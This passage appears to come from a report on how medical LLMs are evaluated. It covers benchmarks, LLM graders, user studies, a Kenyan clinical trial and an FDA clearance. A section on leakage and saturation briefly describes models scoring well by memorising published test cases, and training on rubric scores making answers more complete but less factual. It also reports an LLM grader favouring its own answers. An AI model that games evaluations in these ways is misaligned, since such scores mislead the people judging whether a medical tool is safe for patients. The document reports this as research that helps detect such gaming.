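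Hisada, Orimo and colleagues (2026) adapted 79 HealthBench conversations for Japan in *JHealthBench-L* and used them to score newer models. Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored highest at 0.627, ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 at 0.613 and GPT-6.1 Sol at 0.574. These scores aren't comparable with those on the original HealthBench, because Japanese physicians changed many of the criteria.

One of those changes concerned a person with chest pain. Claude Opus 5.5 correctly advised calling 119, Japan's ambulance number. The original case came from Brazil, so the translated criteria required a Brazilian emergency number. They also penalized the answer for not suggesting aspirin, and it scored 0.51. The same answer scored 0.84 with the adapted criteria. Hisada and colleagues also found faults unrelated to Japan, including an 8-point penalty for correct first-aid advice and a rubric that both rewarded and penalized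 stopping the same drug.

Such faults may do little damage when the aim is to rank models. The 18 models in the Japanese test ranked in nearly the same order under the translated and the adapted criteria. Dixit and Hosseini (2026), in *Are We Grading Properly?*, found something similar in HealthBench Professional, where some criteria give full points to an answer that does "at least one of" several things. When they divided the points among the separate items, scores on the affected conversations fell by as much as 15.9 points, but six models kept the same order. But a device maker has to show that its product exceeds a preset pass mark, as IDx-DR did, and a change of 15 points can determine whether it does.

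### NOHARM

HealthBench gives credit for a good explanation as well as a safe decision. NOHARM, which first appeared in December 2025, grades a model's advice by what would happen to the patient if a doctor followed it. For *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) chose 100 cases across 10 specialties from real messages in which primary care doctors at Stanford asked specialists for advice, and altered the details to protect the patients' identities. Eight LLMs then proposed good and bad actions for each case, such as ordering a urine test or starting an antibiotic, and the team condensed these into 4,249 options.

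Three physicians, at least two of them specialists in the field, rated every option from 1 to 9. A model commits a harm of omission if it fails to recommend an option rated 7 to 9, and a harm of commission if it recommends one rated 1 to 3. A harm is more severe the further the rating is from the midpoint, so omitting a 9 or recommending a 1 is severe. The team called a harm severe only if all three physicians did.

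In the 2026 revision, the team tested 20 recent LLMs and four clinical tools that search medical sources before answering. The systems' advice could have caused severe harm in 2.9 to 24.6 percent of cases, depending on the system, compared with 37 percent for doing nothing. The four clinical tools had the lowest rates. Omissions made up more than 80 percent of the severe errors.

The share due to omission is probably somewhat too high. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their strict automatic grader often counted an action as missing when the answer only implied it. Many omissions also concerned counseling and follow-up, which a doctor might arrange without prompting. The score covers only recommendations that match one of the listed options, so a harmful recommendation that none of the eight LLMs had proposed would not count against a model.

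NOHARM's 1,100 tasks are 100 cases plus ten variants of each, with details changed in ways that should not affect the advice. Results for versions of the same case had an intraclass correlation between 0.5 and 0.85, so by the formula in the last section, the 1,100 tasks count as only about 116 to 183 independent ones. That is enough to distinguish a system that fails in 3 percent of cases from one that fails in 25 percent, but not to show that severe harm is rare. Wu and colleagues warn against reading their percentages as rates among real patients.

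The team maintains a public leaderboard. *No-Harm-Jury* uses a cheaper method in which several LLMs grade the harm in answers to 3,000 questions, producing almost 100,000 scores.

### Checking a summary against its source

Summaries are easier to grade because the grader can compare them with the original. To find hallucinations, the grader checks each sentence of the summary for support in the transcript or record. To find omissions, the grader takes each clinically relevant statement in the source and looks for it in the summary. Asgari and colleagues labeled LLM-written clinical summaries sentence by sentence in this way in a 2025 paper in *npj Digital Medicine*. They treated an error as clinically significant if it could change the diagnosis or the patient's care.

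Even when few sentences contain a hallucination, many summaries can. If 1.5 percent of sentences contain one and the errors are independent, 36 percent of 30-sentence summaries will contain at least one. Hallucination rates also vary widely between studies, from 1.47 to 61.6 percent according to *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a checklist for reporting this kind of research. The checklist also cites a review that found only one of 30 studies of medical summaries analyzed the risk to patients.

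A later study, *One note in three* (2026), examined notes from three AI scribes already in use, tools that write up visits for doctors. It verified 618 errors and graded each for severity. To check the grading scale, a physician graded 20 other errors without seeing the grades LLMs had given them. The physician and the LLMs agreed on 14 and differed by one grade on the other six. The sample is tiny, and the physician was an author of the study and had written the scale.

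Checking an answer against a source can't detect errors in the source. Agnoli and colleagues checked whether the pages cited in Google's AI search summaries supported the summaries' claims, and separately graded the same summaries with HealthBench's rubrics. They found that a summary's accuracy was unrelated to how well its citations supported it.

### How an LLM grades another LLM

Doctors' time limits all three methods. At 30 seconds per criterion, one pass through HealthBench would take a doctor 400 hours, and a manufacturer would have to repeat it for every new version of its product. HealthBench therefore uses an LLM, GPT-4.1, as its grader. The software sends the grader the conversation, the answer and one criterion at a time, and the grader returns "met" or "not met" with a short explanation. The software then adds up the points. The grader's instructions have to settle small questions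 of interpretation. For example, under a prompt in *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (2026), an answer can meet a criterion without including every example listed after "such as".

Researchers check the grader by having physicians judge a sample of the same answers. The researchers then compare how closely the grader agrees with the physicians to how closely the physicians agree with one another.

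| Test | Measure | Grader and physicians | Physicians with one another |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench, as re-measured by Agnoli and colleagues | F1 | 0.707 | 0.681 |
| JHealthBench-L, best of nine graders | F1 | 0.851 | 0.756 |
| NOHARM | Kappa | 0.804 | 0.784 |

F1 combines the share of true cases a grader finds with the share of its positive verdicts that are right, and a perfect score is 1. The best argument for LLM graders is that in all three tests they agreed with physicians at least as closely as physicians agreed with one another. The Japanese test is weaker evidence for this, because it compared the graders with a verdict physicians had settled after review, but measured the physicians' agreement with one another before they resolved their differences.

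Agreement also depends on the task. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (Li, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 49 studies and found agreement of 0.82 to 0.93 for structured documents but only 0.47 to 0.71 for complex reasoning. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a comparison in which the best of five LLM graders reproduced clinicians' ratings on only some of eleven criteria, and concludes that each criterion needs its own check.

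A model used as a grader can agree well with physicians and still score answers too high. In *MeditronFO* (2026), Gemma 4 31B agreed with physicians slightly more than physicians agreed with one another. But it gave OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b a HealthBench score 6.9 points higher than the one OpenAI had reported using GPT-4.1 as the grader. With Qwen3-30B-A3B as the grader, the score was 16.3 points higher. A score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which model graded the answers.

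A grader can also agree with doctors on almost every answer and still miss the dangerous ones. If 1 answer in 1,000 is dangerous, a grader that approves everything agrees with a perfect doctor 99.9 percent of the time. The check therefore has to include enough dangerous answers, as well as answers that the grader passed. In *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (2026), an author reviewed 128 conversations that an LLM had flagged as high-risk and found a concrete fault in every one. The paper acknowledges that this doesn't show how many risky answers the LLM missed.

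Graders are also non-deterministic. When Hisada and colleagues had the same answers graded twice on unchanged criteria, 7.3 percent of the verdicts differed. Most of these reversals cancel out over a large test, and the grader's overall agreement with physicians barely changed across three runs. The noise matters more when a single criterion decides whether an answer is dangerous, so a manufacturer should have such criteria graded several times. None of the 49 studies that Li and colleagues reviewed had tested whether a grader stays consistent over time.

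### Blind spots in common

Repeated grading doesn't catch an error that the grader shares with the model it is grading. Suppose both were trained on the same outdated guideline. The model recommends the old dose, the grader marks it correct, and every rerun gives the same result. Li and colleagues point out that agreement statistics can't distinguish accurate grading from shared ignorance. In their review, 36 of the 49 studies used a grader from the GPT family, and 13 involved no human experts.

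Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, found signs of a related bias. They had 149 US physicians compare pairs of answers without knowing which product had written them, and then gave three LLMs the same task. GPT-5.5 strongly favored its own answers, and its ranking of the products correlated at −0.20 with the physicians' ranking. The correlation was 0.27 for Claude Opus 4.8 and 0.47 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Still, the LLMs generally agreed with the physicians about which product was best.

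Grading with a jury of different models can average out the quirks of each model, but it can't correct a mistake that most of them make. *No-Harm-Jury* cites research in which a varied panel did better than one large grader. But in the study by Feng and colleagues, the combined ranking of the three LLMs had a correlation of −0.07 with the physicians'. In *DischargeBench* (2026), which tests LLMs that explain discharge instructions to simulated patients, adding two leading models as graders did not raise agreement with physicians either.

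Physicians are an imperfect standard too, since those in the study by Feng and colleagues agreed with one another on about three quarters of the comparisons. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) describes LLM graders as valuable for routine monitoring on a scale that clinicians couldn't manage, not as a replacement for clinicians' review. That division of labor seems right, and the FDA's conditions for using such graders, discussed later, are also relevant to it.

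### Errors nobody wrote a criterion for

Even a perfect grader can check an answer only against the criteria it is given. To test this limit, Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Fail*, took OpenAI o3's answers to a sample of HealthBench questions and had another LLM insert a single error into a copy of each, such as a wrong dose or a missed drug interaction. They graded both versions with the same rubric. Clinicians reviewed a sample of the pairs and judged in about 80 percent of reviews that the error would change the diagnosis or the patient's care.

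The original and its corrupted copy most often got the same score. Farrow and colleagues count each pair as 1 if the original scores higher, 0.5 for a tie and 0 if the corrupted copy scores higher, then average the results. Chance would give an average of 0.5, and HealthBench reached only 0.599. This means the original scored higher only about 20 percentage points more often than the corrupted copy did. HealthBench Professional, which has about two criteria per conversation, was close to chance.

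Wrong doses were among the errors that rubrics were worst at detecting, although clinicians strongly agreed that these errors mattered. An answer that recommends acetaminophen at a hundred times the right dose still meets a criterion that only requires it to recommend the drug. A doctor writing the rubric could add a criterion for the dose, but not for every other number that a model might get wrong. Grading with rubrics therefore runs into the earlier problem of listing hazards in advance.

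Criteria that name specific facts work better. In a separate experiment on medical questions with known false answers, Farrow and colleagues removed such criteria from the rubrics. Among the hardest pairs, the share with tied scores rose from under 4 percent to 39 percent.

In one test, checking each claim in an answer against search results found about 78 percent of the planted errors that the rubrics had missed. But it also flagged claims in 55 percent of the original answers, and nobody had verified whether those claims were wrong. A tester using this method would still need a clinician to separate real errors from false alarms.

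### Leaked and saturated tests

A model can score well on a test because its training data included the test, a problem known as leakage. HealthBench is vulnerable to this because all its conversations and criteria are public. Wu and colleagues guarded against it by publishing only 30 percent of NOHARM. They also deliberately gave two models the published solutions, one in its prompt and the other through training. Both did almost perfectly on the public cases but not on the private ones. None of the real products showed that pattern, which is good evidence that none had memorized the published cases.

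A developer can train a model for the style of a test even when the test cases are private. Researchers already use rubric scores as a training signal, and Farrow and colleagues cite work in which this made answers more complete but less factual. A model trained that way could score higher while becoming more dangerous.

Saturation is easier to deal with because someone can write a harder test. For *A Rubric-Based Controlled Comparison of Frontier Language Models* (2026), Ismail, Chen and Merali wrote five difficult cases with 184 criteria, 108 of which they considered critical. GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro all failed to meet 55 of the critical ones. Hard cases separate models that an easier test would rank equally. However, the more deliberately an author chooses hard cases, the less readers can infer from the failure rate about ordinary patients.

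### Do the test questions resemble clinical work?

Most benchmark questions are shorter and tidier than a real case, and doctors can seldom resolve a case with one written reply. OpenAI itself notes that doctors don't normally write chat-style answers, so HealthBench's comparison between models and physicians may favor the models. NOHARM uses real consultations, but the model can't read the rest of the patient's chart or ask a question.

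Some evidence suggests that the choice of questions matters less than one might fear. Feng and colleagues compared answers to 620 real questions that physicians had sent to OpenEvidence and 187 questions from HealthBench. OpenEvidence's product ranked first for accuracy on both sets, winning 25 percentage points more comparisons than it lost on the real questions and 14 points more on HealthBench's. The same product therefore won on the artificial questions, but they understated its lead. OpenEvidence supplied the real questions and sent out the surveys, so an independent repeat would be valuable. Only tests with real users can show whether patients and clinicians would use the answers well.

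### What an average hides

An average score can hide a dangerous answer. If a chatbot scores 0.70 on each of 999 questions and 0 on one more because it recommends a lethal dose, its average falls from 0.7000 to 0.6993, and both round to 0.70. Averages can also hide large swings within one conversation. In *ThReadMed-QA* (2026), which uses patients' real follow-up questions, GPT-5's best reply in each conversation averaged 87.6 out of 100 and its worst averaged 39.1.

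The remedy is to report serious failures separately, as NOHARM does with severe harm. OpenAI also did this for HealthBench, reporting an error rate for high-stakes situations. Its figures date from the launch of GPT-5, so they can't be used to judge current models, but they show why a separate error rate is useful.

| Model | Overall HealthBench score (%) | Errors in high-stakes situations (%) |
|---|---|---|
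| GPT-4o | 32.0 | 20.6 |
| o1 | 41.8 | 18.5 |
| o4-mini | 50.1 | 11.2 |
| GPT-5 (main) | 54.3 | 1.8 |
| o3 | 59.8 | 3.4 |
| GPT-5 (thinking) | 67.2 | 0.4 |

The main version of GPT-5 scored lower overall than o3 but had about half the error rate in high-stakes situations, so a buyer who compared only overall scores would have chosen the riskier model.

Before a manufacturer enters such an error rate in its risk file, it has to combine the rate with the share of its own users' consultations that are urgent, and a clinician has to judge how many of the benchmark's errors would have put a patient in danger.

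## Do test results predict what happens with patients and clinicians?

In a benchmark, the model receives a complete case and a grader reads everything it writes. In real use, someone decides what to tell the model, interprets the reply and acts on it. Information can get lost at each step, but a person can also catch a mistake. A model tested alone can therefore have a much lower or much higher error rate than the people who use it.

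### The Oxford experiment

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, measured the difference with 1,298 adults in Britain. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student who gets a sudden, severe headache at the cinema. They agreed on the best action for each, on a five-point scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms.

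Each participant played the patient in one or two scenarios, chose an action and named the conditions behind the choice. The team randomly assigned participants to consult GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to use whatever they would normally use at home, which was mostly an internet search or their own knowledge. Each of the four groups gave 600 answers.

When the LLMs received the full scenarios directly, they chose the right action 56.3 percent of the time. People who consulted the LLMs chose it less than 44.2 percent of the time, about as often as the controls. The gap between the LLMs alone and the people using them was much wider for naming a relevant condition.

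| A relevant condition appears in | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's answer to the full scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| The model's conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| The participant's final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |

The controls, who did not use an LLM, named a relevant condition in a little under half of their answers. Their odds of doing so were 1.76 times those of the participants who used one.

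On average, about 26 percentage points were lost before the chatbot had named a relevant condition, and at least another 34 between its replies and the participant's answer. To find out why, the team read 30 of the conversations. In 16 of them, the opening message left out something the model needed, and only seven of those users mentioned more symptoms later. The models also made mistakes. Two users described symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words, but one was correctly told to seek emergency care and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

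The later loss came from how participants chose among the chatbot's suggestions. The models suggested 2.2 conditions per conversation, and 34 percent of these were right. The participants' final lists were right 39 percent of the time, so they barely separated good suggestions from bad ones.

Ordinary tests would not have predicted these results. Bean and colleagues collected 236 MedQA questions about the same conditions and found that the models' scores were largely uncorrelated with the participants' success. In several cases, a model scored above 80 percent on the questions while fewer than 20 percent of its users got the scenario right. The team also tried LLMs as substitutes for the participants. These simulated patients chose the right action 57 percent of the time, but their results were far too uniform. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, all ten simulated patients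 were right or all ten were wrong. Their success at naming conditions was also unrelated to that of the real participants.

The participants weren't ill, so the experiment couldn't include the effects of pain or fear. The three models also date from 2024, and OpenAI said it had since corrected some of the problems (Riddle, 2026, *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn*). A newer model might do better by asking more questions. But giving a model more medical knowledge would probably not be enough to help people name the condition, because the 2024 models could already name it about 95 percent of the time.

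### The dispute over ChatGPT Health

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for consumers' health questions, on January 7, 2026. Two days later, Ramaswamy and colleagues began testing its triage (*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, 2026). Clinicians had written 30 scenarios in two versions each, one with only symptoms and history and one that added findings such as laboratory results and vital signs. The team presented each of the resulting 60 vignettes in 16 variations, which combined four factors: the patient's race and gender, a remark that could bias the judgment of urgency, and an obstacle to getting care. This produced 960 responses.

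ChatGPT Health had to choose between monitoring at home, seeing a doctor in the next few weeks, seeing one within 24 to 48 hours, and going to the emergency department now. For emergencies in which only the last option was acceptable, it chose something less urgent in 33 of 64 responses (52 percent). For patients who could safely stay at home, it recommended more urgent care than necessary in 65 percent of responses. Race, gender and obstacles to care had no statistically significant effect.

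The 64 responses cover only two illnesses, though news stories reported that the chatbot had missed half of emergencies. Worsening asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. The other five concerned diabetic ketoacidosis, in which a lack of insulin lets acids build up in the blood. In an additional test with stroke, severe allergic reaction, meningitis and a torn aorta, ChatGPT Health chose D in all 128 responses. Pooling all six illnesses lowers the under-triage rate to 17 percent, but neither figure is a rate among real patients.

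The errors don't seem to have come from a lack of knowledge. In one response, the chatbot identified "early or mild diabetic ketoacidosis" and still chose C. A built-in safeguard was also inconsistent. For a patient with suicidal thoughts who had identified a method, a banner offering crisis help appeared in all 16 responses to the version of the case without test results and in none of the 16 to the version with them.

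OpenAI objected that the design "does not reflect how health conversations in ChatGPT typically unfold", Healthcare Brew (2026) reported. According to Medical Economics, the company also argued that it had built the product for conversations of several messages. The test prompt instructed the chatbot to use only the information provided and to choose one letter even if it would normally ask a question. Ramaswamy and colleagues had already argued that a chatbot that fails with clean clinical information is unlikely to do better with the incomplete messages that patients write.

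Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) tested OpenAI's objection in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*. They lacked access to ChatGPT Health, so they gave the 60 vignettes, without the added biasing remarks or obstacles, to six other models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They varied the wording of the case and the form of the answer. When a model answered in free text, two LLMs converted its main recommendation into a letter.

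| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Acceptable triage, all 60 vignettes | Under-triage, four emergency vignettes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Letter, explanation and confidence | 81.8% | 16.7% |
| Original | Free text | 80.6% | 35.4% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | Free text | 78.7% | 50.0% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | Letter only | 84.4% | 20.8% |

The measured risk in an emergency rose from 17 to 50 percent, although the facts of the cases stayed the same. Every free-text answer that counted as under-triage was scored C. For ketoacidosis without test results, the models typically told the patient to check glucose and ketones immediately, see someone that day, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or they couldn't take them. The scale has no letter for such a plan. Of all the free-text answers, 60 percent gave advice that depended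 on something the patient still had to check or report.

The format can also shift the result the other way. In an earlier experiment with a different asthma case, Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended emergency care in all 25 free-text answers but in none of the 25 where it had to choose a letter. Fraile Navarro and colleagues concluded from that experiment that natural conversation improves triage, but withdrew the general claim after the larger test. A physician who checked some of the answers disagreed with the original standard for asthma and considered C appropriate, so part of the measured error may be a disagreement between doctors.

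OpenAI was right that the format matters, but that is not evidence that real conversations go better. A plan that depends on a ketone reading is safe only if the patient takes the reading and acts on it, and the Oxford participants often didn't follow the advice they got. Fraile Navarro and colleagues think the most important missing experiment is one in which the model can ask questions and gets answers from a fixed script. That experiment would test whether the model asks the right questions, but not whether a frightened patient answers them correctly.

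### AI Consult in Nairobi

Clinicians know which symptoms matter, so they might lose less information than the public. The largest body of evidence on this comes from Penda Health, a network of clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its patients see a clinical officer, who has three years of training and a one-year internship. Penda's tool, AI Consult, uses GPT-4o to read the record as the clinician fills it in. It shows a green check mark if it finds no problem, a yellow bell for a moderate concern, and a red alert for a serious one. The clinician must acknowledge a red alert but may overrule it.

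In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) randomly gave AI Consult, a decision support tool, to about half of the clinicians in each of 15 clinics and compared nearly 40,000 visits. A panel of 108 physicians then rated the records of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. In the main study period, clinicians with AI Consult made 16 percent fewer diagnostic errors, or one fewer for every 18 visits, and 13 percent fewer treatment errors, or one fewer for every 14 visits.

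These benefits also depended on how Penda introduced the tool. During the first month, clinicians with the tool left serious (red) alerts unresolved almost as often as colleagues without it, whose alerts the software recorded but did not display. The reduction in treatment errors that month was only 4 percent, too small to distinguish from chance. Penda then made the tool faster, coached clinicians individually and showed them how they compared with their peers. After that, the share of visits that ended with an unresolved red alert fell to 20 percent with the tool, compared with 40 percent without it. Testing GPT-4o's answers could not have predicted that coaching would make such a difference.

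It is less clear whether patients got better. In follow-up calls eight days after the visit, 3.8 percent of patients in the AI group and 4.3 percent of the others said they were not feeling better, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Only about 39 percent of patients answered. Patients' reports may also be a poor guide to the quality of care, because those who had received inappropriate drugs were less likely to seek care elsewhere than those whose drugs were all appropriate. OpenAI funded the study, helped to analyze it and selected the physicians who rated the visits.

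*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a separate trial, led from outside Penda and OpenAI, that measured the effect on patients. The trial randomized 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. Experts judged whether each patient's treatment had failed within 14 days. Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2 percent) whose clinician had the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0 percent) whose clinician did not. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23 percent lower with the tool, but the 95 percent confidence interval ran from 45 percent lower to 8 percent higher.

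The results from the records were more favorable. Among 2,000 visits that experts reviewed, the odds of an appropriate diagnosis and of an appropriate treatment plan were each about 70 percent higher with AI Consult. Spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 cents per patient, while the model cost 4 cents. Better care may have prevented too few failures for the trial to detect, since most patients recover either way. Some of the improvement may also have been in the notes rather than the care, because the tool prompts clinicians to write more.

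Individual patients can still benefit greatly. Michigan Public (2026) describes a clinical officer who heard a whooshing sound in an infant's chest, a sign of a possible heart defect. She credited AI Consult with helping her find something she would otherwise have missed, and a specialist confirmed the diagnosis.

### Can a clinician's review control the risk?

Manufacturers often rely on a clinician to check what an LLM has written. In a risk file, this control reduces the rate of dangerous advice that reaches patients to

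rate of dangerous advice × (1 − share the clinician catches)

If an LLM drafts dangerous advice once in 1,000 cases and clinicians catch 90 percent of these errors, one patient in 10,000 is exposed. If they catch half, it is one in 2,000. The benefit of clinician review therefore depends on the share of errors caught, which a manufacturer can measure by planting errors among correct drafts. If reviewers catch all 30 of 30 planted errors, the rule of three shows only, with 95 percent confidence, that they miss fewer than about one in ten.

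The main reason for doubt is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice without checking it. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) cites a review of research from aviation, medicine and the military that found people skip these checks especially often when they have a lot to think about. A clinician with a full waiting room is in that position, and the median consultation in the Kenyan trial lasted 11 minutes.

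Experiments with doctors have found the same weakness. *AI Consilium* describes a randomized study by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI recommendations made clinicians' diagnoses less accurate, even when they were shown a visual explanation. In another study it cites, explanations made physicians more likely to agree with a diagnosis, although the explanations contained errors. A tool can improve doctors' accuracy on average and still lead them into mistakes they would not have made alone, as the title of *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) indicates.

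LLM errors are also hard to notice because they are as fluent as correct answers. One suggestion at the MHRA's workshop was to show a confidence score so that clinicians know which answers to check. But in *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026), the chatbots stated high confidence in 95.6 percent of their ratings, including all 23 in which they under-triaged an emergency, so a clinician who checked only low-confidence answers would have missed all 23 errors.

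The Oxford participants filtered out few of the chatbots' faulty suggestions. Of the conditions the chatbots suggested, 66 percent were wrong, compared with 61 percent of those the participants gave as answers. Doctors should do better, but even careful review by doctors is unreliable. When two physicians in Korom and colleagues' panel rated the same visit, they agreed poorly on whether it contained an error (kappa 0.22 to 0.29, depending on the kind of error), even though they had training, worked examples and no patient waiting.

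Clinicians can also err by rejecting good advice. Agweyu and colleagues had experts review 1,000 of AI Consult's red alerts, and the experts rated 918 as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate and 42 as at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. Clinicians fully followed the advice in only 195 cases, and the experts considered the clinician's decision unjustified in 716. At least 634 of those unjustified decisions must have involved advice rated safe and appropriate, so ignoring good advice, or following only part of it, was much more common than accepting bad advice.

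This result does not apply to every product. With AI Consult, the clinician makes a decision and the software checks it. If the software misses an error, the patient is usually no worse off than without it, and a bad alert does harm only if it leads the clinician to change a sound decision. With a tool that drafts a treatment plan for a doctor to sign, any error the doctor misses reaches the patient. The same model with the same error rate is probably more dangerous when it drafts plans than when it checks decisions, even though both products keep a "human in the loop".

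### The same model in two settings

GPT-4o was one of the three models in the Oxford study and the model behind AI Consult. It didn't help members of the public choose the right action, but it helped clinical officers make fewer errors. The versions and tasks differed, so this is not a controlled comparison, but no one would have expected both results from GPT-4o's benchmark scores. Its error rate of about one in five in HealthBench's high-stakes situations would look disqualifying in a risk file, yet the model was still useful as a second check on a trained person's work.

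Test scores can also make LLMs look more useful to doctors than they are. *AI Consilium* cites a randomized trial in which GPT-4 alone did well on diagnostic cases, but doctors with access to it did not reason significantly better than doctors with conventional resources. In a later trial on treatment decisions, doctors with GPT-4 scored higher but took longer.

Whether an LLM helps also depends on what people would do without it. Robert Wachter, a doctor at the University of California, San Francisco, told Riddle that AI advice is substantially better than nothing for people who struggle to afford or reach a doctor. The Oxford controls had the internet, which is harder to beat than nothing. A test that compares a model only with a list of correct answers can't show whether patients would be better off with it.

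Laboratory tests are still necessary because trials with patients are too small to find rare harms. In the Kenyan trial, reviewers attributed no serious harm to AI Consult among the 4,693 patients in its group. By the rule of three, the true rate could still be about 6 in 10,000, or roughly 250 patients a year across Penda's 400,000 annual visits. Agweyu and colleagues report an estimate that a trial would need more than 100,000 patients to detect even a modest difference in rare events such as deaths and hospital admissions. A laboratory can run that many cases in days and include as many heart attacks as needed, but only a study with real users can estimate how often they will act on a dangerous answer.

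## How have devices built on these models been cleared?

In September 2026, a spokesperson for the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) told MedTech Dive that the FDA had authorized more than 1,500 devices with an AI component, but none that were generative. Three months earlier, UpDoc had announced FDA clearance for what it described as the first medical software with "patient-facing large language models". Both statements can be defended because UpDoc's language model plays no part in deciding treatment. Other companies have won clearance for products built on foundation models by limiting the output to a fixed list.

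### UpDoc's insulin app

UpDoc's product helps adults with type 2 diabetes adjust their insulin between appointments. Too little insulin leaves blood glucose high, and too much can push it dangerously low. The FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* divides the product into a web portal for clinicians, an app for patients, and a cloud application made up of a Conversation Service and a Clinical Service.

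The clinician first enters a treatment plan, which includes the insulin type, starting and maximum doses, glucose target, and rule for changing the dose. The patient then reports glucose readings, insulin taken, meals and symptoms by typing, chatting or speaking. The cloud application computes the next dose from these data and the plan. According to the law firm Steptoe, the language model handles the conversation and a locked, deterministic algorithm sets the dose.

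Suppose the plan is to average the last three fasting readings and raise the dose by 10 percent if the average is above 130 mg/dL. A patient who takes 20 units reports 140, 150 and 160. The average is 150, so the new dose is 22 units. The algorithm will calculate the same dose every time it receives those readings, however the patient phrased them.

By default, the algorithm can't change the dose by more than 20 percent at a time, and the clinician decides how often the dose may rise, typically every 3 to 10 days. If the patient reports a symptom that the plan doesn't cover, the system locks and tells the patient to seek medical attention.

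The FDA compared UpDoc with d-Nav, an older insulin calculator with the same intended use. The "Clinical Studies" section of the decision summary reads only "Not applicable". The company wrote in its own summary, which the FDA (2025) published with the December 23 clearance letter, that "No clinical testing was performed". The evidence consisted of software tests, cybersecurity tests, and usability studies in which patients and clinicians carried out the critical tasks.

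That is far less than the 900-person trial of IDx-DR, but it is defensible for the dosing algorithm. Anyone with the plan and the readings can work out the right dose by hand, so engineers can check thousands of combinations without recruiting a patient. The clinician remains responsible for the quality of the plan, as they would be without the app.

The FDA also authorized a predetermined change control plan (PCCP), which lists changes the company may make without a new submission. These include new insulin products, a different maximum configurable dose, more languages and new ways to enter data. After any change, the software must pass all its automated tests and the dosing must remain deterministic. Data imported from another source must match manually entered values exactly.

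A 100 percent pass rate is a sensible requirement for a deterministic calculator, because the calculator will give the same result whenever a test is repeated. The same pass rate would be much weaker evidence that the conversational agent understands patients. If the agent understood all of 300 recorded patients, the rule of three would still allow an error rate of up to 1 percent. The plan treats support for Spanish or Mandarin as a change to the user interface, like new icons. If the agent also has to understand patients who speak those languages, its accuracy in each language needs a separate test.

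### What can still go wrong in the conversation?

The algorithm computes the right dose only if it receives the right data. Suppose the same patient has readings of 115, 120 and 125. The average is 120, so the dose should stay at 20 units. But if the patient says "one fifteen" and the agent records it as "one fifty", the average becomes 132 and the algorithm raises the dose to 22 units, as the plan requires.

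UpDoc's limits reduce the severity of such mistakes. Under the default 20 percent limit, one misheard reading could raise a dose of 20 units to 24 at most. Repeated mistakes could do more damage. Four such increases in a row would slightly more than double the dose (1.2⁴ ≈ 2.07), unless the dose reached the clinician's maximum first.

Symptoms are harder to record than numbers. A patient might say she felt "a bit wobbly before lunch", which could be a sign of low blood glucose. If the agent doesn't record this as a symptom, the lock doesn't take effect and the dose may rise when it should fall. According to the company's summary, UpDoc "does not interpret or diagnose symptoms" and only logs whether they are present. But in a spoken conversation, the agent has to decide whether "a bit wobbly" counts as a symptom.

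Errors can also occur when the dose is sent back to the patient by voice or chat. "Sixteen units" sounds much like "sixty units", and a language model that rephrases an instruction could change its meaning or add reassurance that isn't in the plan.

Manufacturers have simple ways to control most of these risks. UpDoc can take readings directly from a Bluetooth glucose meter, which avoids speech. An app can also show the patient each number it has recognized and ask for confirmation, and it can display the dose exactly as the algorithm computed it.

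The remaining errors can be measured because every spoken reading has one right answer. A tester could record people with different accents in quiet and noisy rooms and count the mistakes. Neither FDA document reports such an error rate. The decision summary concludes that users in the usability studies could operate the device without dangerous errors, but doesn't give the number of participants.

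### Why the FDA may not count UpDoc as generative

Neither document mentions a language model or generative AI. They describe "voice and chat interfaces" for entering data, and the FDA placed UpDoc in the same category as other drug dose calculators. The claim to be first comes from the company's June 25, 2026 announcement, which also introduced $18 million in new funding (UpDoc, 2026). *A Pathway for Clinical AI Developers Opens*, an alert from the law firm McGuireWoods, attributes the claim to the company.

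The most likely explanation is that the FDA classifies a device by the medical function it reviewed. UpDoc's medical function is to calculate a dose, and its language model is a way of entering data, like a keypad. That would explain how UpDoc can be the first cleared device to include a patient-facing LLM when the FDA has yet to authorize a device whose medical output comes from a generative model. This is an inference, since HHS did not mention UpDoc in the statement that MedTech Dive reported.

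The count may also have missed it. The FDA's public list, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*, identifies authorized products mainly by AI-related terms in their summaries, so a product whose summary lacks those terms would be easy to miss. The agency warns that the list is not comprehensive, and it is still exploring ways to tag devices that contain LLMs. Whichever explanation is right, a hospital cannot learn from the two documents which language model the product uses with patients or how often that model misinterprets what they say.

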